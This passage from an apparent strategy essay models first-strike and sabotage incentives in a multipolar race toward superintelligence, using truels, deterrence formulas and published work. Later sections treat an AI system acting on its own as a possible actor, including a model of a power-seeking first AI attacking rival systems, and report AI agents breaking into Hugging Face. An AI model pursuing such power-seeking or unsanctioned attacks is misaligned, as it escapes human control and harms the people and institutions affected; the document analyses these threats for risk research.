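Katzke and Futerman say a country could race without a serious risk of war only if its nuclear-armed adversaries did not understand ASI, did not know how close it was, or thought they could win the race themselves. A close race might therefore restrain China, but it would not restrain a nuclear power that had no chance of winning. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja say a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

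More actors also means more chances to make a mistake. If every state monitors every other, two states have two monitoring relationships, three have six and five have twenty. Suppose each state has a 5% chance per year of mistaking a given rival's harmless project for a bid for dominance, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 10% with two states, 26% with three and 64% with five. The 5% is only an illustration, but the number of relationships grows this fast whatever the error rate.

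A second potential saboteur might make the threat to the leader more convincing. Delaney's first two estimates imply a 42% chance that a given rival would see the danger and act on it. With two such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 66%. If the leader is still 60% likely to back down, the probability of deterrence rises from 25% to 40%.

However, each saboteur would rather the other took the risk, like the passengers in the lifeboat who wait for someone else to jump. Suppose that each rival gains twice as much from stopping the leader as it loses by attacking. A single rival would certainly attack. If two rivals decide separately and neither can count on the other, each attacks half the time in equilibrium, so there is a 25% chance that neither does. With three rivals, the chance that nobody attacks rises to 35%, so adding saboteurs can make the leader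 safer.

Not every rival would gain from stopping the leader. Suppose three projects would reach ASI in 12, 18 and 24 months if nobody interfered. Sabotage that delays the leader by nine months puts the second project in front, so that project has a motive to attack. The third project would gain nothing from this attack, because it would still finish six months behind the second. To finish first, it would have to delay the leader by more than a year and the second project by more than six months. It might want to attack anyway if it feared that someone would lose control of ASI, since a delay gives everyone more time to prevent that.

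Delaying the leader of an AI race may only change which of the saboteur's rivals wins, whereas killing the strongest player in a truel leaves the weakest in a duel it might win.

On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios (2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The talks could help each country explain what it would regard as a bid for dominance. But any limits the two agree on would not bind Russia or any other country that could carry out a serious cyberattack.

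### Why a weak bystander may not gain

In many truels, the weakest player does well because the two stronger ones fight each other. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) predicts much worse outcomes for countries outside the top rank. Without an international agreement that stops the development of dangerous AI, it predicts that the superpowers will race for ASI until one of them dominates the world, a country that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader, or humanity loses control of the technology.

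Middle powers can do little about any of these outcomes. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI project by refusing to supply equipment, but the superpowers would probably develop their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would not be very credible, because its red line would be unclear and the country could not carry it out in small steps.

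The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes its patron wins. For the wager to succeed, the patron must reach ASI first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If the patron had a 50% chance of reaching ASI first and an 80% chance of meeting each of the other three conditions, the wager would succeed about one time in four.

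The weakest player in a truel also has poor prospects if it hardly ever hits. In Shipman's example, cutting that player's accuracy from 1/3 to 0.02 would lower its chance of winning from 39.7% to 2.6%.

A bystander also needs to be able to attack the winner afterwards. Winning a gunfight doesn't make a player harder to hit, but a country that wins the race to ASI may become impossible for anyone else to harm. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the leader's advantage can only grow once the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI.

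Suppose that in Shipman's truel the weakest player, again with an accuracy of 1/3, gets exactly one shot at whoever survives the fight between the other two, after which the survivor can no longer be hit. The weakest player's chance of winning falls only from 39.7% to 33.3%, but it falls to zero if the survivor can't be hit at all. So a middle power's chances fall only a little if it has a short time to act after the superpowers finish fighting, but they fall to zero if it has no time.

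This favours acting early. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* argues that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should use their influence while the United States still needs their help to beat China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial*, a sequel to the paper on the Vassal's Wager, recommends a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent ASI, without assuming the superpowers will cooperate at first. A coalition should be more effective than one country, but it could still lose to a much stronger rival. In the four-person duel, the three weak players lost to the strong one about half the time or more.

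Some middle powers hope to become stronger competitors instead. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, in which a country influences, develops and uses AI in its own interests. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* asks whether this is realistic if the best models continue to need huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital. Chatham House also describes countries that commit fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. This is a milder version of the Vassal's Wager, and a reasonable choice if AI develops slowly enough for a country to change its mind later.

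Middle powers could also become more dangerous as their position gets worse. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that countries which fail to grasp how fast AI is progressing may end up desperate, with an incentive to hinder that progress worldwide. Those in the lead would be wrong to ignore such a country, as players in a truel ignore the weakest shooter, because it can still do damage even if it cannot win.

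### Ranking, damage and tracing in 2026

Players in a truel know who is strongest. In September 2026, it was hard to tell which AI model was strongest, even among those anyone could test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, announced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index on 7 September, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. A saboteur using the index to target the leader would have found two models tied for first place, and a different model in the lead three weeks later.

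The ranking of countries looks steadier than the ranking of companies, because all three of those models are American. SiliconANGLE (2026), in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, reports a score of 46.3 for a Chinese model that its maker ranks above other openly available ones. Public scores therefore give a government better information about which country to fear than about which laboratory to attack, but it can't rely on them to reveal a model that its developer is keeping secret.

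A truel also assumes that a hit is permanent. A partial pause at OpenAI in August 2026 gives a rough idea of what a short interruption does. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and four days later the model shared first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking. The pause was voluntary, but it left OpenAI's staff and equipment intact, so it resembles a cyberattack that interrupts training far more than a missile strike. It suggests that a leading project might keep its position after the mildest forms of sabotage.

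Severe attacks would cause longer delays. Delaney thinks that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could set AI development back by years, but such an attack would hardly be limited. Between these extremes, the delay depends on how well the target has prepared. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against its rivals' new weapons, without slowing progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war.

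Resilience could also make losing the race less final. RAND argues that firms or nations that lose the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they are better at withstanding and recovering from the disruption it causes. A country that believed this would have less reason to attack the leader. But Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because the same protection would help a state planning a bid for dominance. Resilience is therefore reassuring only if rivals also believe they could survive coming second.

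Finally, everyone in a truel sees who fired, but an attack by AI agents can take days to trace. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on the 16th. On the 20th, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An outside investigator without access to OpenAI's records might have needed longer.

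If only two rivals can carry out an attack, the victim can at least guess who was responsible. With three, the victim may retaliate against the wrong one, and one rival could secretly attack another in the hope that the victim will fight the third. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make such deception easier by imitating another country's methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer who fears sabotage will be cautious whoever the saboteur might be. This is a good explanation of the developer's caution, but it leaves nothing to restrain the saboteur. Among three perfect shots, the bystander can deter the other two from firing only if he would know which of them had fired.

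## A condition for striking first, applied to several AI actors

An actor deciding whether to strike has to weigh the danger from bystanders against several other things, and the condition below combines them. This condition is an original illustration, not a published result. Its numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of any real danger.

Suppose *n* actors can each try to disable any other, and one of them must either strike a particular rival now or hold fire. Being disabled is worth 0 to this actor, and surviving alongside all its rivals is worth 1. Five more numbers matter:

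- *s* is the chance that the strike disables its target.
- *r* is the chance that the target disables the striker in return.
- *k* is the chance that a given bystander disables the striker.
- *a* is the chance that a given rival disables an actor that held fire.
- *w* is the value of surviving with one rival fewer.

An actor that holds fire has to survive *n* − 1 rivals, so holding fire is worth (1 − *a*)^(*n*−1). A striker has to survive the target's reply and *n* − 2 bystanders. If it does, its position is worth *w* when the strike worked and 1 when it failed, or 1 + *s*(*w* − 1) on average. Striking is therefore better if

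(1 − *r*)(1 − *k*)^(*n*−2)[1 + *s*(*w* − 1)] > (1 − *a*)^(*n*−1).

The left side minus the right side is the first-strike incentive. The formula treats all the dangers as independent.

Several earlier results are special cases of this condition. In the standoff among three perfect shots, *k* is 1, so the left side is zero and nobody gains by firing. On the last move of a game with a known end, *r*, *k* and *a* are all zero, so a perfect shot fires if *w* is above 1. If three players each hit half the time and the survivors fight to the death, *k* is 2/3 after a hit, so a hit is worth making only if *w* is above 3, which matches the earlier duel formula.

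Nuclear deterrence corresponds to an *r* close to 1. Suppose two powers each have a 90% chance of destroying an attacker in return, and a strike works 70% of the time. If neither expects an attack, striking is worthwhile only if *w* is above about 14. But a power that is 95% sure its rival will destroy it if it waits is better off striking even if *w* is only 1.5. A secure second strike is therefore much better at preventing attacks for gain than attacks out of fear.

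### The effect of one more actor

Adding an actor multiplies the value of striking by 1 − *k* and the value of holding fire by 1 − *a*. If *w* stays the same, another actor discourages striking when *k* is greater than *a* and encourages it when *k* is smaller.

The following table shows both effects, with *s* at 0.7 and *w* at 1.5. Alert bystanders (*r* = 0.2, *k* = 0.4, *a* = 0.3) are more dangerous to a striker than to an actor that waits, while passive bystanders (*r* = 0.5, *k* = 0.1, *a* = 0.2) are less dangerous to a striker.

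| Number of actors | Alert bystanders: strike | Alert bystanders: hold fire | Passive bystanders: strike | Passive bystanders: hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **1.080** | 0.700 | 0.675 | **0.800** |
| 3 | **0.648** | 0.490 | 0.608 | **0.640** |
| 4 | **0.389** | 0.343 | **0.547** | 0.512 |
| 5 | 0.233 | **0.240** | **0.492** | 0.410 |

With alert bystanders, striking pays for two, three or four actors but not for five. With passive bystanders, it does not pay for two or three but does for four. (With only two actors there are no bystanders, and the columns differ only in *r* and *a*.)

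Some of these results would change with slightly different numbers. Five actors with alert bystanders, for example, would strike if *a* were 0.31 instead of 0.30. The motive for striking also varies with the number of actors. If nobody expected an attack, two actors with the alert-bystander numbers would still strike, because 1.08 is greater than 1, but three would not.

Striking lowers an actor's chance of survival in every row with three or more actors. With four actors and passive bystanders, a striker survives 41% of the time, and an actor that holds fire 51%. An actor gains from striking only because surviving with fewer rivals is worth more to it.

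The condition also understates the value of waiting, because it leaves out the chance that rivals will disable one another, which is the weakest player's main advantage in many truels. In the same four-actor case, an actor should hold fire if it thinks there is more than about a 14% chance that someone else will disable one of its rivals.

NSI (2021), a research firm, argues that deterrence theory doesn't change when there are three major powers instead of two. That holds for this condition in that every actor makes the same comparison, however many rivals it has. But the arrival of another actor can still change the best choice, even if the existing actors' weapons and aims stay the same.

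### Sabotage that nobody can trace

An AI actor might be a state, a company or an AI system acting on its own. For any of these, secrecy is an obvious way to reduce *k*. If bystanders cannot tell who carried out an attack, they have no more reason to attack the saboteur than anyone else, so *k* falls to about the same level as *a*. The condition then becomes

(1 − *r*)[1 + *s*(*w* − 1)] > 1 − *a*.

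The number of actors drops out of the condition when a saboteur cannot be traced, because the saboteur is in effect fighting a duel with its target. With the numbers used for alert bystanders, it would then gain by striking whether there were five actors or fifty. Bystanders protect a potential victim only if a strike makes them more dangerous to the attacker than they would have been anyway.

For *k* to fall below *a*, bystanders would have to become less of a threat to the striker than before, which secrecy alone doesn't explain. They might blame somebody else, turn on the weakened victim or be too frightened to act.

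*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) examines how attackers can benefit from one another's reputations. Its model has one defender and any number of potential attackers. The defender sees imperfect evidence of who attacked, and retaliates against a suspect only if the benefit of punishing a guilty suspect outweighs the risk of punishing an innocent one.

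Suppose there are three suspects, and the evidence points to the right one 60% of the time and to each of the others 20% of the time. If all three attack equally often and the evidence points to A, A is 60% likely to be guilty. If B starts attacking twice as often as the others, the same evidence makes A only 50% likely to be guilty. A defender who wants to be at least 55% sure will now not punish A, so A has more reason to attack. In general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too.

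Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already notorious for hacking, which made it an easy country to blame.

Retaliation in this model comes from the victim, so secrecy lowers *r* as well as *k*. Better tracing doesn't always restore deterrence. Reducing false alarms helps, but detecting more attacks whose origin is hard to identify can make attacks more common. A defender who can commit to a policy in advance may do best to retaliate less after especially ambiguous attacks.

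### Backups, retaliation and the value of winning

Backups and dispersed computing reduce *s*, because a project with copies of its models elsewhere can survive the loss of a data centre. They can also raise *r*, because a surviving target is better able to hit back. Suppose a successful strike prevents any reply, while a failed one provokes a fatal reply two times in three. With *s* at 0.7, this gives the *r* of 0.2 used for alert bystanders. If backups cut *s* to 0.3, *r* rises to 0.47 and striking first is no longer advantageous, however many actors there are.

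This example also shows why *r* and *s* shouldn't be treated as independent. If *r* stayed at 0.2, two actors with the alert-bystander numbers would gain from strikes that always failed, only because *r* is below *a*. A failed strike doesn't make the target less dangerous, so anyone using the condition should change *r* and *s* together.

States and companies differ most in *r*. A company that loses its data centres may have no means of retaliation unless a government acts for it, but a state in the same position still has its armed forces. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages that AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower rivals in ways that leave their nuclear deterrents intact, so *r* could remain high. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance, for example if AI could locate every submarine and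 mobile missile launcher. This would both reduce *r* and make victory more valuable.

A winner-take-all prize raises *w*. But if the prize is all that matters and the actors are equally likely to win it, removing one rival raises each survivor's chance from 1/*n* to 1/(*n* − 1). Then *w* is *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 with two actors, 1.5 with three and 1.25 with five. The fixed value of 1.5 is therefore right only for three equal actors.

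Letting *w* fall in this way doesn't change which choice is better in any row with alert bystanders. With passive bystanders, striking now is the better choice for two or five actors, but not for three or four. Adding a fourth actor made a first strike worthwhile in the table only because the value of removing a rival stayed the same as the group grew.

When the actors are unequal, *w* depends on the target. Suppose three projects have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of reaching a decisive AI first, and that the survivors inherit a disabled project's chances in proportion to their own. Disabling the leader would multiply either weaker project's chances by 2.5, while the leader could multiply its own by about 1.4 at most. The leader is the most attractive target and has the least to gain from striking. This holds only while every project has some chance of winning.

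### Striking every rival at once

An attack by many copies of an AI system might hit all the rivals together, which would leave no bystanders. The attacker would then have to survive retaliation from *n* − 1 targets. If the dangers are independent and *W* is the average value of surviving such an attempt, striking pays if

(1 − *r*)^(*n*−1)*W* > (1 − *a*)^(*n*−1).

If *r* is below *a*, the condition for striking first holds even for an actor that wants only to survive, and adding rivals strengthens the case for striking. If *r* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.2, *W* has to be above 1.6 with two actors and above 4.1 with four.

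The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model an attempt of this kind by the first AI system able to seek power on its own. In their simplest version, it defeats a later system if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system is behind. The speed at which the systems develop doesn't matter if it is the same for both. If an attack takes six days to prepare, a defence takes three and the lag is about 60 days, the first system almost certainly wins. If an attack takes about 30 days and the lag is about 15, it almost certainly fails.

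Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first system's lead to shrink as more projects join the race. If an attack takes six months and a defence takes one, the first system needs a lead of more than five months to succeed. When projects finish at random times over two years, the average lead is eight months with two projects, six with three and 4.8 with four. More competitors could therefore reduce *s*, which the table holds constant.

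This model assumes that the first system will attack as soon as it can. It shows whether an attack would succeed, but leaves out the danger of not attacking and the consequences of a failed attack.

### When fear feeds on itself

The danger of holding fire depends on what the other actors expect, so *a* should vary with those expectations. Take three actors with *r* at 0.5, *s* at 0.7 and *w* at 1.5. Suppose everyone expects peace, apart from a 2% chance that a given rival attacks anyway and succeeds. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a bystander would disable a striker. Striking is then worth 0.61 and holding fire 0.96, so everyone holds fire.

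Now suppose everyone expects everyone else to strike a rival chosen at random. Each rival aims at a given actor half the time and hits 70% of the time, so *a* is 0.35. Bystanders are equally dangerous to an actor that strikes, so *k* is also 0.35. Striking is now worth 0.44 and holding fire 0.42, so everyone strikes. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, but the actors do less than half as well when they expect war.

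With four actors, each rival would aim at a given actor only a third of the time, so *a* would fall to 0.23. Holding fire would then be better, and the expectation of a general war would no longer be self-fulfilling. A fourth actor had the opposite effect in the table, where every newcomer added another 20% danger. The difference comes from how many rivals each actor can attack. Missiles aimed at one country can't be used against another, but an actor could perhaps reuse a successful cyberattack against all its rivals.

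Baliga and colleagues find only one equilibrium in their model, even though each attacker's aggression encourages the others. Suspicion of each attacker depends on how aggressive it is relative to the others, so if every attacker became twice as aggressive, each would face at least as much retaliation as before. The attackers also pose no danger to one another and never strike out of fear. In a group of AI rivals, each could hide behind the others and would also have to worry about being hit.

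Fear can also increase *a* gradually, through the nervousness and false alarms that Schelling described. Suppose an actor has a 5% chance of disabling a given rival by mistake, and each percentage point of total danger it faces adds 0.2 points to this. If every actor behaves in the same way, then

*a* = 0.05 + 0.2(*n* − 1)*a*.

| Number of actors | Chance that a given rival attacks successfully |
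|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 6 | Rises without settling |

With passive bystanders, four actors can tolerate an *a* of up to 18%, and five can tolerate up to 16%. Four nervous actors would therefore hold fire, but adding a fifth actor would raise everyone's fear enough to make a deliberate strike worthwhile.

Schelling briefly considers false alarms among more than two players. Two rivals who also need to watch a third have less reason to make their warning systems less sensitive, but they can still gain by doing so together. He compares them to two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building. Each needs to be ready for a burglar, but both would be safer if they agreed to be a little slower to shoot. Two AI powers could similarly agree to delay automated responses to a suspected cyberattack, even if a third refused to join.

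### Published models of war among several actors

The condition allows for only one striker, so unlike *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, it cannot cover coalitions. Three years after that paper, *Multipolar nuclear stability* still described the effect of additional armed sides as "not well understood".

In Gallop (2016), *More dangerous than dyads*, the effect can go in either direction. Three states bargain over one policy that will apply to all of them. The possible policies lie on a line, and each state has a favourite point on it. The states know one another's strength and can make binding agreements. Two states in this position would always find a compromise that both preferred to war, but three sometimes cannot, because each has two possible targets.

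In one of his examples, the states are equally strong and their favourite policies are at 0, 0.5 and 1. The state at 0 would rather attack the middle state than accept any policy above 0.375, while the state at 1 would rather attack the state at 0 than accept anything below 0.4. No policy satisfies both, so there is a war if outsiders stay out. But the state at 1 would join a war between the other two. This makes attacking the middle state less attractive, so the state at 0 becomes willing to accept anything up to 0.625. Any policy between 0.4 and 0.625 now keeps the peace. A third actor can therefore create the danger of war, and can also remove it by raising *k*.

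War occurs in about 1% of the nearly seven million combinations of strengths, costs and preferences that Gallop simulates. He also reports that 15% of real military disputes among more than two states become wars, compared with 2% of disputes between two states. This comparison exaggerates the effect of additional states if serious disputes attract more of them.

In *Multilateral War Bargaining* (2014), Krainin reaches the opposite conclusion about three players. In his model, war never occurs if nothing changes over time and everyone is fully informed, although the threat of war still determines who allies with whom. War also never occurs in Gallop's model if the three states divide something up instead of choosing one policy for everybody. Rivals could divide computer chips or AI profits, but a decision on whether anyone may build a superintelligence applies to all of them, so it seems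 closer to choosing one policy, where bargaining can fail.

Strength is unlikely to stay constant in an AI race. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models bargaining among any number of countries whose strength can change at random. The condition above can represent expected changes only through *a* and *w*. It also leaves out the option of striking later, which may be better for a player whose accuracy is improving.

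### Allies and temporary damage

Alliances between actors would break the assumption that the dangers are independent. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* studies the successors of Alexander the Great and two periods of division in China, and argues that systems of three powers are more warlike than systems of two or of more than three. The two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, and if one power suddenly declines, the other two race to attack it. Three historical cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that a weakened AI power could face two attackers at once, each afraid that the other would take everything.

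An alliance that defends its members could prevent an attack by raising *k*, each bystander's chance of disabling the striker. With four actors and passive bystanders, striking is no longer worthwhile once *k* rises from 10% to 13%. A modest promise of defense might produce that increase if the allies could identify the attacker.

The condition also assumes that a disabled actor never recovers. If the target of sabotage can rebuild, the strike removes a rival only temporarily. In the same four-actor case, the target would have to stay disabled for about three-quarters of the period that matters for the strike to be worth the risk. An actor that expects to recover from sabotage also has less to fear from not striking first. A target that recovers has another chance to retaliate, so a striker should count later retaliation as part of *r*.
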